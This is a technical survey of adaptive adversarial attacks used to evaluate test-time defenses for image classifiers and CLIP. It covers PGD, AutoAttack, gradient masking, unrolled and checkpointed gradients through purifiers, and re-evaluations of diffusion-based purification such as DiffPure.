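# Adaptive attacks for evaluating test-time adversarial defenses

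## Test-time defenses and the attacks that test them

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. A test-time defense tries to undo the alteration while the model classifies the image, by cleaning the image, adjusting the model or changing the text prompt that some models compare with the image. Researchers evaluate a defense by attacking it, and the result depends heavily on the attack. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense and targets the model with the defense running. Many published evaluations instead computed the attack on the undefended model and then checked whether the defense could correct the resulting errors. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine test-time defenses with attacks fitted to each and found all nine less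 robust than originally reported.

The usual alternative to a test-time defense is adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples before deployment. It takes a lot of computation and tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images. People keep proposing test-time defenses because one that works on an existing model and needs no training would avoid both problems.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

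Let $x$ be an image, written as $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and let $y$ be its correct label. A classifier $f$ gives every class $k$ a score $f_k(x)$ and predicts the class with the highest one. The image $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d .$$

The l-infinity norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the limit on it. Papers state budgets in 255ths because ordinary image files store 256 levels per colour value. A budget of $\epsilon=8/255$ lets the attacker move every value up or down by as much as eight levels. This is the usual budget for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Work on larger images often uses a smaller one. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) judged changes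 of 2/255 completely imperceptible and thought that a user paying close attention might notice 4/255.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. If a score is the dot product $w^\top x$, the attacker adds $\epsilon$ to each input value with a positive weight and subtracts it from each with a negative weight. With $n$ weights of average size $m$, the score moves by $\epsilon mn$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with weights averaging 0.01, a budget of 1/255 shifts the score by about 5.9. Random noise of the same size barely changes the score because its contributions cancel on average. The linear model is an incomplete account of deep networks, since *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports strongly non-linear behaviour even within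 a small perturbation of an image. In practice, though, the direction of a perturbation still matters far more than its size, and the gradient supplies a direction.

Misclassification is all or nothing, which gives an attacker no slope to follow. Attackers therefore maximise a smooth loss $L$, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class:

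$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call this the inner maximisation problem because in adversarial training it sits inside the outer problem of choosing weights $\theta$ to make the worst-case loss small. An attacker of a finished model keeps $\theta$ fixed and solves only the inner problem.

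### PGD, APGD and AutoAttack

Goodfellow and colleagues solved it in one step, by adding $\epsilon$ times the sign of the loss gradient to the image (the fast gradient sign method, FGSM). Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t),y)\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ back to the edge of the budget, and keeps all pixel values between 0 and 1. The search starts at the clean image or at a random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture concerned ordinary networks, whose gradients are informative, but a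 test-time defense can make the gradients uninformative.

PGD sometimes fails on ordinary networks too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of these failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, APGD (Auto-PGD), starts with a step of $2\epsilon$. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was left unchanged at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it resumes from the best image found so far. A momentum term carries part of the previous move into the next one. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

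The trouble with cross-entropy is one of scale. Multiplying all of a model's raw class scores (its logits, $z$) by 1,000 changes no prediction, but it drives $p_y$ so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero. On one CIFAR-10 model Croce and Hein found almost every gradient entry equal to zero, and simply dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective. They also proposed a loss that such scaling cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio:

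$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{k\ne y} z_k \;-\; z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. A constant that multiplies every logit appears above and below the line and cancels.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings: APGD on cross-entropy, APGD on a targeted version of DLR, the gradient-based FAB, and Square Attack, which queries the model up to 5,000 times per image without using gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They offered it as a minimum test for new defenses. AutoAttack suits models that compute the same differentiable function every time, but Croce, Gowal and colleagues warn that it was not designed for defenses that optimise something at test time.

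### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

The true robust accuracy of a model is the share of test images for which no successful $\delta$ exists anywhere within the budget. Nobody can check that by enumeration. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could only stay put or move by one level, there would be $3^{3072}$ candidates, a number with more than 1,400 digits. So researchers run an attack and count the images that survive it. An image survives either because no adversarial example exists or because the search missed one, and the count does not distinguish the two. Writing $R_A$ for the accuracy under attack $A$ and $R^*$ for the true value,

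$$R_A\ \ge\ R^*\quad\text{for every attack }A .$$

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) attach this caveat even to figures from AutoAttack. It puts attacker and defender in unequal positions. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack refutes a claim of robustness, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

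The gap between $R_A$ and $R^*$ can come simply from running an attack for too few iterations. When Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make a vision-language model output an exact sentence of their choosing, 500 iterations of APGD succeeded much less often than 10,000. Combining attacks also helps, because if an image counts as robust only when it survives all of them, adding an attack can lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it. A guaranteed lower bound on $R^*$ requires a mathematical proof, and according to Croce and Hein, the provable defenses available in 2020 were not competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets.

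### How test-time defenses work

A static model has fixed weights and applies the same computation to every image. Test-time defenses add a computation that depends on the image, and Croce and colleagues group them by what that computation changes.

Input purification alters the image before the classifier receives it. AID-purifier uses a second network, trained to distinguish perturbed images from clean ones, and adjusts each image until that network classifies it as clean. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) introduces test-time counterattack (TTC) for the image-and-text model CLIP. TTC adds a small perturbation that moves the model's internal representation of the image away from where it started. The reasoning is that an attacked image's representation is already poorly placed for classification, so almost any large move will help.

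Model adaptation changes the weights, the internal activations or the prompt instead of the image. One defense in the 2022 study adds corrections to each layer's activations so that they fit a simpler pattern typical of clean data. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a CLIP defense that generates new visual and textual prompts for every image. A defense can also adapt the model and change the image, so the two families overlap.

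Both families draw on the same few components. All nine defenses in the 2022 study used an iterative algorithm; five of them ran gradient descent at test time, with anything from a single step to 40. Seven relied on an auxiliary network, three involved randomness, and one used a collection of external images. A defense with all four components would look like this:

```
x + δ  →  random draw  →  iterative purification  →  classifier  →  label
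          (noise, crops)   (auxiliary network,       (adapted weights,
                            external images)          activations or prompt)
```

PGD works by passing the loss gradient back along this chain, from the label to the pixels. Each component interferes in its own way.

| Component | Effect on a standard attack |
|---|---|
| Random draw | Two runs on the same image give different gradients, so a single run is a poor guide to the average loss |
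| Iterative algorithm | The derivative of a long loop can shrink to nothing or grow without limit, and some of its steps may have no derivative |
| Auxiliary network | A gradient taken through the classifier alone omits the network that rewrote the image |
| External images | The label depends on data that the attacker may have to guess |

Test-time defenses are also slow to attack, because an attack has to repeat the defense's whole computation at every step. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, excludes models with zero gradients, randomised models and models that optimise during inference. This keeps its figures comparable, but it also means that most test-time defenses never undergo a standard test, and their inventors choose the attack themselves.

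### Two attackers

Write $f$ for the static model and $F(x;\xi)$ for the same model with its defense, where $\xi$ stands for the defense's random draws. A defense-oblivious attacker knows the weights and gradients of $f$ and has never heard of the defense. This attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)$$

and sends the result to $F$. Xing and colleagues assume such an attacker in their main experiments: someone with full access to the deployed model's weights and gradients, but not to the operations that the end user performs at test time. They also discuss the harsher case in an appendix.

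An adaptive attacker knows the purification procedure, its settings and thresholds, and the weights of any auxiliary network, and solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,L\big(F(x+\delta;\xi),y\big).$$

The expectation is needed because even this attacker cannot predict the random draws. Athalye and colleagues give the attacker full access to the classifier and defense, but reveal only the distribution of the test-time randomness. Croce and colleagues also withhold the state of the random number generator, though they sometimes fix the seed to test whether a defense's robustness comes from optimisation or chance. If a defense uses external data and always draws on the same stored images, the attacker may have them; otherwise, the attacker has to estimate their source. Liu and colleagues adopt the adaptive threat model for their defense and define the perturbation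 as the worst case against the full pipeline.

"White-box" usually describes an attacker with full access, but the term does not specify whether the attack is oblivious or adaptive. An attack that uses every weight of the classifier is white-box with respect to $f$ and can still be oblivious with respect to $F$. Researchers disagree about which attacker is more realistic. However, both choose from the same set of perturbations, so the best adaptive attack is at least as strong as any oblivious one. If an evaluation reports that its adaptive attack did less damage than an oblivious one, the adaptive attack failed to find more damaging perturbations in that set.

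### Gradient masking

The most common reason for such a failure is gradient masking, where the defended model has no gradients useful to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues call this masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from the defense's design, and they distinguish three forms.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. For example, if a defense rounds every pixel to one of eight levels, its output is flat almost everywhere and jumps in between. The derivative is then zero at nearly every point, so PGD makes no progress. Numerical instability can unintentionally have the same effect. Operations that are differentiable on paper can too, if following their gradient fails to raise the loss over any appreciable distance.

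A defense that adds fresh noise or picks a random crop has stochastic gradients, which change on each run. If an attacker samples the gradient only once per step, each step depends on that one random draw.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long loops. A purifier that takes 40 steps behaves like an extremely deep network when unrolled, and its derivative is a product of 40 factors. If each factor halves the signal, about a trillionth of it remains after all 40. If each factor increases the signal by 50%, it grows about eleven million times.

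Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a single 2018 conference that claimed robustness against white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks designed to get around the obfuscation defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially. Obfuscated gradients therefore make adversarial examples harder to find with one particular method but do not remove them. A test-time defense that loops, samples and rounds can produce all three forms of obfuscated gradients at once.

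### CLIP and its fragility

Most test-time defenses of 2025 and 2026 protect CLIP, which Radford and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP consists of an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$ that map pictures and sentences into one shared space. During training it received batches of 32,768 images with their captions and learned to place each image close to its own caption and far from the others. To classify a picture, the user writes a sentence $t_k$ for every class, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose sentence lies closest by cosine similarity:

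$$s_k(x)=\frac{\langle\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\rangle}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\psi(t_k)\|},\qquad p_k(x)=\frac{\exp(s_k(x)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j(x)/\tau)} .$$

This is zero-shot classification, which lets the user name new classes without training anything. The best of the original models reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, without using its training labels. The temperature $\tau$ is learned, and training caps the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. The temperature doesn't affect which class scores highest, but it does change the loss that an attacker tries to maximize. At a multiplier of 100, a lead of 0.05 in cosine similarity makes one class about 148 times as probable as another; without the multiplier, the ratio would be 1.05.

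Once the user has fixed the sentences, their embeddings are constants, and CLIP is an ordinary differentiable image classifier. PGD applies to it unchanged, and anyone can download the weights. Xing and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 61.51% on clean images across 16 datasets. A ten-step PGD attack reduced it to 2.70% at $\epsilon=1/255$ and to 0.09% at 4/255. Even the 2.70% probably overstates the model's robustness, since ten steps is a weak attack. Schlarmann and colleagues used 100 iterations of APGD with each of two losses on a larger CLIP model and 14 datasets. At 2/255, its accuracy was 0.0% on 13 of them and 0.1% on the other.

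Part of the explanation is that CLIP's training included no adversarial examples. The margins are also thin. Salvatore and colleagues report that a natural image has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with a plain description of its content, while white noise scores about 0.25 with the same description. For a given sentence, they also collected images that CLIP matches to it with a similarity of at least 0.6, most of which would mean nothing to a person. They estimated that this set spans more than 135,000 of the 150,528 available independent directions, compared with about 20 for natural photographs of one kind of scene. A string of gibberish gave much the same result as a real description. They argue that a set spanning so many directions passes close to every image, so a small change can move any image into any class. This distance argument rests on a toy model with ellipsoids. The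 support from real networks is a correlation across 18 of them, in which those with smaller sets were more robust.

A second explanation involves the modality gap, CLIP's tendency to place images and texts in separate regions of their shared space. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) links a wider gap to lower robustness, but it tests the kind of disturbance that quantization causes, and it is unclear how well this result applies to a deliberate l-infinity attack.

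Unmodified CLIP has almost no robust accuracy at 4/255, so if a defended CLIP scores 20% or 50% there, nearly all of that accuracy comes either from the test-time procedure or from an attack that failed to reach the underlying model. Several of the CIFAR-10 defenses in the 2022 study were instead added to an adversarially trained model that was already fairly robust, so even a useless defense could score respectably.

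## Computing gradients through the whole defense

To run PGD on a defended model, an adaptive attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original image, computed through every operation the defense applies to it. Many purifiers run a loop of optimisation steps at test time. A loop with a fixed number of differentiable steps is a composite function, like a deep network, so the chain rule applies. Several inventors of these purifiers considered such a loop too difficult or too computationally demanding to differentiate, but in most cases it is neither. In practice, the computation can still run out of memory, lose accuracy over many steps, or omit part of the derivative without warning.

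### Unrolling the loop

Suppose a defense cleans an image by lowering an auxiliary loss $A$, such as a detector network's estimate of the probability that the image is adversarial. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ is

$$P(x)=x-\eta\,\nabla A(x).$$

Let $x_0=x+\delta$ be the image the attacker submits, let $x_{k+1}=P(x_k)$, and let the classifier $f$ receive $x_N$. Unrolling the loop means writing out its $N$ steps in sequence, like $N$ extra layers in front of the classifier.

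The Jacobian of a step is the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. The first term of $P$ contributes the identity matrix $I$. The second contributes the derivative of a gradient, which is the Hessian $H_A$, the matrix of second derivatives of $A$:

$$J_P(x)=I-\eta H_A(x).$$

The chain rule multiplies the Jacobians of all $N$ steps. Because Hessians are symmetric, the gradient that the attacker needs is

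$$\nabla_{x_0}L=\big(I-\eta H_A(x_0)\big)\big(I-\eta H_A(x_1)\big)\cdots\big(I-\eta H_A(x_{N-1})\big)\,\nabla_{x_N}L\big(f(x_N),y\big).$$

The computation starts with the classifier's gradient $g$ at the purified image. Then, for each purification step from last to first, it replaces $g$ with $g-\eta H_A(x_k)g$. Automatic differentiation computes the product $H_A(x_k)g$ by differentiating the scalar $\nabla A(x_k)\cdot g$ with $g$ held fixed. This takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient and avoids building the Hessian, which would have about 22.7 billion entries for a 224 by 224 colour image.

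### A purifier in two dimensions

A small example shows how much the product of Jacobians can matter. Take an "image" with two values and the auxiliary loss $A(x)=\tfrac12(0.1\,x_1^2+1.5\,x_2^2)$, where the subscripts now number the coordinates. The Hessian is $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,1.5)$ everywhere. With $\eta=1$, each purification step multiplies the first coordinate by $0.9$ and the second by $-0.5$. The second changes sign because the step overshoots the minimum. After $N=5$ steps,

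$$J=\mathrm{diag}(0.9^5,\,(-0.5)^5)\approx\mathrm{diag}(0.590,\,-0.031).$$

Let the attacker's goal be to raise the score $w\cdot x_N$ with $w=(0.2,\,1)$. On the undefended model the gradient is $w$ itself, and the second coordinate matters five times as much as the first. Through the defense the gradient is

$$Jw\approx(0.118,\,-0.031).$$

Now the first coordinate affects the score almost four times as much as the second, and the attacker should lower the second coordinate. A sign step of size $\epsilon$ along this gradient raises the score by about $0.149\epsilon$. An attacker who treats the purifier as the identity on the backward pass follows $w$ instead and raises both coordinates, which increases the score by only $0.087\epsilon$.

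The gradient also depends on details of the loop, such as the number of steps. If the defense took four steps instead of five, the gradient would be about $(0.131,\,0.063)$, and raising both coordinates would be correct. An attacker who mistook one count for the other would push the second coordinate the wrong way. In this example the gradient is the same at every point because $A$ is quadratic. For a real purifier, the Hessian changes from image to image, so the attacker has to repeat the whole computation at every PGD step.

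### Vanishing and exploding products

$N$ steps multiply the gradient by $(1-\eta\lambda)^N$ along a direction in which $A$ has constant curvature $\lambda$. The gradient shrinks if $0 < \lambda < 2/\eta$ and grows if $\lambda > 2/\eta$ or $\lambda < 0$. Negative curvature is common because the auxiliary losses of neural networks are not convex. In the two-dimensional example, forty steps would leave 1.5% of the gradient in the first coordinate and almost none in the second.

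A small gradient does not stop PGD, because PGD uses only the sign of each entry. The attack fails when the entries are too small for the number format to represent, or when rounding errors exceed them.

A purifier that preserves the content of images has to remain sensitive to some changes in the input. If its Jacobian were tiny everywhere, it would shrink the distance between any two images so much that a dog and a lorry would come out nearly identical. An exact gradient can find the changes that still affect the output, unless the purifier has shattered gradients, for example because it rounds pixel values.

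### The second-order terms

An unrolled gradient needs derivatives of $\nabla A$, which machine-learning libraries do not track by default. PyTorch returns gradients as plain numbers, with no record of how they depend on the image, unless the code requests that record. If a purifier's code relies on this default, each $\nabla A(x_k)$ is treated as a constant, so the computed derivative of $x_N$ with respect to $x_0$ is exactly $I$. The attack runs without an error and appears to differentiate the whole defense, but it computes the same gradient as the identity approximation.

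Activation functions can also remove the second-order terms. Networks built from ReLU or leaky ReLU units are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Some curvature usually remains because $A$ applies a curved function, such as cross-entropy, to the network's output, but it disappears when $A$ is the raw output.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, encountered this problem in a purifier based on an energy-based model, a network that assigns low values to plausible images. The purifier takes 1,500 small steps to lower that network's output, adding noise at each one. The original network used leaky ReLU, which made the exact gradient and the identity approximation equivalent. Its inventors had reported 54.9% robust accuracy, and a re-evaluation gave 53.5%. Du and colleagues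 then trained a version with the same structure but a smooth activation function. Its robust accuracy was 49.8% when the attack used the identity approximation and 6.08% when it used the exact gradient.

The 6.08% is for the smooth version, so it does not directly measure the original. But it makes the original's figure hard to believe, because the two scored about the same under the weaker attack. A natural further test would be to run the original on adversarial examples made for the smooth version.

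### Memory and checkpointing

Backpropagation ordinarily stores each layer's intermediate results until it has used them. For an unrolled defense, it must store the auxiliary network's activations for all $N$ steps, so memory grows in proportion to $N$. On a 16-gigabyte GPU, Du and colleagues could not fit more than 150 steps of the energy-based purifier for a single CIFAR-10 image.

Gradient checkpointing avoids this by keeping only the images between steps and recomputing everything else when it is needed:

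```
forward, without storing activations:
    for k = 0 … N−1:   save x_k and its noise z_k
                       x_{k+1} = step(x_k, z_k)
g = gradient of the loss at x_N
backward:
    for k = N−1 … 0:   u = step(x_k, z_k), now storing activations
                       g = gradient of sum(u · g) with respect to x_k,
                           treating the old g as a constant
                       discard the activations
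```

Only one step's activations are in memory at any time. Saving 1,500 CIFAR-10 images in 32-bit numbers takes only about 18 megabytes, and the noise takes about the same amount. The method requires an additional forward computation. Du and colleagues found that memory use stayed constant as the number of steps rose and that the running time doubled.

Checkpointing applies the same chain rule as ordinary backpropagation, so it should give the same gradient up to rounding. This is easy to check on a loop short enough to fit in memory without checkpointing. Du and colleagues found that the gradients agreed to between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-7}$. On a long loop, one can check that every recomputed state equals the saved one.

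### Two purifiers from the 2022 study

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defenses and did not need to approximate the purifier for two of them. Yoon and colleagues' purifier adds Gaussian noise to the image and then takes ten steps of the form $x_i=x_{i-1}+\alpha_{i-1}s(x_{i-1})$. The network $s$ estimates the score, which is the direction in which images become more probable. The defense repeats the whole process with ten noise draws and averages the classifier's probabilities.

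The original evaluation of this defense found 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its strongest attack averaged over the noise but replaced the purification loop with the identity on the backward pass. Croce and colleagues noted that the loop is differentiable. A score is mathematically a gradient, but here a network outputs it directly in a forward pass, so backpropagating through the loop does not require second derivatives. Ten steps of APGD, with each gradient averaged over 200 noise draws, reduced robust accuracy to 33.7%.

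Their gradient was nearly complete. They left out the dependence of the step size $\alpha$ on the image after finding that including it did not improve the attack. The number of noise draws changed along with the gradient, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, later attacked the same purifier with both kinds of gradient. Accuracy under attack was 66.91% with the identity approximation and 33.48% with direct backpropagation, which suggests that most of the earlier drop came from the gradient. The purifier does add some robustness, since the classifier on its own scores 0%.

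The defense by Qian and colleagues trains a discriminator alongside the classifier. At test time, it moves each image a single gradient step in the direction that makes the discriminator more likely to rate it as clean. The reported robust accuracy of 65.07% was measured on adversarial examples transferred from static models. In that evaluation, examples computed on the defense's own underlying classifier did less damage than examples from a different, adversarially trained model. Croce and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifier's gradients were misleading.

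They changed the published code only to let gradients flow through the purification step, then attacked the full defense with APGD on two losses. Robust accuracy fell to 12.6%. Part of the original error came from the classifier, which on its own had a robust accuracy of only 7.7% under a strong attack with many restarts. The final figure is low because the classifier is weak and the purifier adds only about five percentage points.

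### Diffusion purification and the adjoint method

The longest differentiable loops in this field belong to purifiers built on diffusion models, which generate images by starting with noise and removing it gradually. DiffPure, by Nie and colleagues (2022), is the best-known example. It first mixes the submitted image with Gaussian noise, intended to drown out the adversarial perturbation, and then has the diffusion model remove the noise. On CIFAR-10 this takes 100 denoising steps. In the discrete form of the process, each step is

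$$x_{t-1}=a_t x_t-b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\sigma_t z_t,$$

where the network $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts the noise in the image, $z_t$ is fresh noise, and $a_t$, $b_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are fixed numbers. The Jacobian of the step is $a_tI-b_t\,\partial\epsilon_\theta/\partial x_t$, which has the same form as before. The fresh noise is a constant as far as the derivative is concerned.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) points out that the denoising network has tens of layers and runs at every step, so the unrolled defense has thousands of layers. Nie and colleagues could not store the activations for all of them, so they used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation in continuous time. The gradient obeys a second differential equation, which a numerical solver can integrate backwards while storing very little information. According to *Demystifying Adversarial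 Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the DiffPure paper reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with gradients estimated this way.

As Lee and Kim explain, the adjoint method is exact in theory, but its accuracy in practice depends on the solver. The defense also takes discrete steps, and the derivative of a discrete process can differ from that of its continuous counterpart. In the extreme case of the two-dimensional purifier, a continuous version running for the same total time would multiply the second coordinate by $e^{-7.5}\approx0.0006$, whereas the five discrete steps multiply it by $-0.031$. Even a perfect solver would therefore give the attacker a derivative with the wrong sign for that coordinate. DiffPure's steps are much finer, so the errors are less obvious, but it takes a hundred steps.

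To get around the memory limit, Lee and Kim proposed a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove a given amount of noise in many short steps or a few long ones, so the attacker backpropagates directly through a version with fewer steps and then tests the resulting images on the full defense. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy under PGD was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients.

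SODEF, one of the nine defenses in the 2022 study, gives a more direct comparison. It is not based on diffusion, but puts a differential-equation layer inside the classifier, and it is small enough for full backpropagation. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 57.76% with adjoint gradients and 49.28% with full gradients. The same model without SODEF scored 53.69%, so the adjoint gradients had made SODEF appear to improve robustness when it actually reduced it.

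### DiffAttack and losses at intermediate steps

Kang and colleagues brought checkpointing to attacks on diffusion purifiers, under the name of segment-wise forwarding-backwarding. They also changed the attacker's loss, because a gradient that starts at the classifier might vanish or explode over thousands of layers. During purification, the image passes through the same noise levels twice, once on the way up and once on the way down. The additional loss measures the distance between the two versions at sampled noise levels:

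$$L_{\text{dev}}=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\alpha(t)\,\mathbb{E}\,d(x_t,x'_t)\big].$$

Here $x_t$ is the image while the defense is adding noise, $x'_t$ is the image at the same noise level during denoising, and $\alpha(t)$ is a weight. Raising this loss drives the reconstruction away from the original, and gradients from the intermediate terms have a shorter path back to the pixels. Kang and colleagues reported that their attack lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points compared with earlier attacks, leaving DiffPure with a robust accuracy of 46.88%.

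They support the loss with a theorem that bounds the deviation between the two processes in terms of the error in the model's score estimates. A large enough deviation would therefore imply a large error. However, the bound also contains additive constants, and the distance it limits can never exceed 1. When the constants are large enough, the bound holds whatever the error is, so the case for the loss rests on experiments.

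Later experiments are unfavourable to DiffAttack. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, observe that it still used the adjoint method for DiffPure, so its gain was measured with a poor gradient. When they corrected the gradients, the DiffAttack loss did no better than plain cross-entropy on DiffPure, and on one ImageNet classifier it left robust accuracy 9.4 points higher than cross-entropy did. Du and colleagues re-tested DiffAttack's adversarial images by averaging the classifier's output over 50 purifications of each, and found a robust accuracy of 61.57%, well above the published 46.88%. They attribute such gaps partly to counting an image as broken the first time any random purification fails.

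### Errors in exact-gradient code

By 2024, several groups were attacking DiffPure with checkpointed gradients that should have been exact, but their results were inconsistent. Kassis and colleagues examined the available code and found errors in every implementation.

One error came from rounding. A widely used solver library and the checkpointing code store the time variable in different number formats, so the two values diverge slightly over many small additions. The recomputed steps therefore run the denoising network at slightly different times from the original steps. On a CIFAR-10 image, with DiffPure's usual 100 steps, the resulting error was as large as the gradient.

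In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging gradients over all random purifications is ineffective, and they attack selected vulnerable purifications instead. Kassis and colleagues found another error in the *DiffHammer* code, which computed the forward pass in short steps but the backward pass in long steps, starting from states that belonged to the short ones. At *DiffHammer*'s own settings, the resulting gradient error was again about as large as the gradient itself. A smaller discrepancy arose because the GPU library could choose a different algorithm when it recomputed a step. Forcing it to choose consistently eliminated the discrepancy.

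Kassis and colleagues corrected these problems and reran three attacks on DiffPure and on GDMP, a related purifier. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An image counts as broken if even one of ten purifications leads to an error.

| Defense | Attack | Gradients from *DiffHammer*'s code | Corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Standard loss | 36.91% | 17.19% |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% |
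| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% |
| GDMP | Standard loss | 31.05% | 7.03% |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 37.70% | 3.91% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 27.54% | 7.81% |

Every figure falls by more than half. The standard-loss rows also differ in the attack algorithm, with PGD in one column and AutoAttack in the other, but the figures fall in the other rows too. The supposedly exact gradient already looked suspect in the old results, where it left DiffPure at 36.91% on this measure, higher than the 32.81% from the identity approximation.

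Against a majority vote over ten purifications, which is harder to attack than a single purification, *DiffHammer*'s selective method reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 38.28% and the standard attack reduced it to 39.45%, a difference of three images in 256. Against GDMP, the selective method was clearly worse, leaving accuracy at 25.39% compared with 16.8% for the standard attack. These results weaken *DiffHammer*'s argument against averaging, at least for the two purifiers tested.

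### Guided purifiers and missing paths

GDMP had a further problem. At each denoising step it pulls the image back towards the one originally submitted, so that the content survives heavier noise. The submitted image therefore affects the result through the start of the loop and also through every later step. Suppose the pull at step $k$ is $-c_k(x_k-x_0)$. Its derivative with respect to $x_0$ is $c_kI$, and the correct gradient contains an additional sum,

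$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}c_k\,\nabla_{x_{k+1}}L,$$

which ordinary checkpointing leaves out because it follows only the chain from $x_{k+1}$ to $x_k$. Real guidance terms are often themselves gradients of a similarity measure, so their contribution also needs the second derivatives that libraries disable by default. For GDMP on a CIFAR-10 image, Kassis and colleagues found that omitting the guidance terms could produce an error more than 10,000 times the size of the true gradient.

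GDMP's measured robust accuracy fell as attacks used more accurate gradients. It was 90.06% under an attack that ignored the purifier, 75.59% with the identity approximation, about 24% with the surrogate process, and 19.53% with the full gradient, including the guidance terms.

The most extreme case is MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates its output from pure noise and uses the submitted image only as guidance. If the gradient computation omits the guidance terms, no path connects the image to the loss, and the attacker has no meaningful gradient. The original paper reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%. With the missing terms restored, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 purifications. When a single misclassification among the 128 counted as a successful attack, robust accuracy was 2.73%.

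### How robust DiffPure is

The following figures are all for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. One comes from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), which attributes the defense's robustness to randomness in both the noising and denoising phases.

| Source | Gradient | Purifications used to judge each image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | One | 70.64% |
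| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | One | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | Adjoint, with intermediate losses | One | 46.88% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | Checkpointed | One | 62.11% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Checkpointed, corrected | One | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues, larger classifier | Checkpointed, corrected | Majority of ten | 39.45% |
| Du and colleagues | Checkpointed | Average of 50 | 42.75% |

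The attacks, classifiers and test images differ, so small gaps between the results mean little. The 62.11% result shows that a checkpointed gradient does not guarantee a strong attack. *ADBM* (2024) similarly criticizes another early checkpointing attack for using too few iterations or noise samples.

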